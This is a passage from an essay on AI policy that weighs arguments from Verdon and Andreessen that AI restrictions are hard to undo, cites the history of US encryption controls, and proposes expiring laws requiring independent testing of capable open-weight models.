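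Optimists also deny that restrictions are easy to undo. Verdon fears that limits on AI would leave one company or country in charge of everyone else, and a dictatorship with the only powerful AI might last a very long time. Andreessen argues from his experience with social media. He accepts that every country bans some content and that there is "no absolutist free speech position". But he says that once a system exists to restrict even the worst content, officials and pressure groups will always demand more restrictions, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability".

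History doesn't support the word "inevitability". The American government relaxed its controls on encryption in 2000, after enforcing them for years. But the controls had lasted so long that websites still had weak ciphers 15 years later, so his worry is reasonable.

The safety camp could respond by proposing rules that expire. A law could require independent tests of the most capable open-weight models for two years, then lapse unless legislators renewed it, so a mistaken restriction would end without a repeal. Andreessen could reply that temporary powers tend to get renewed. Legislators could make renewal harder by requiring the testers to publish how many dangerous models they found and how many harmless ones they delayed.
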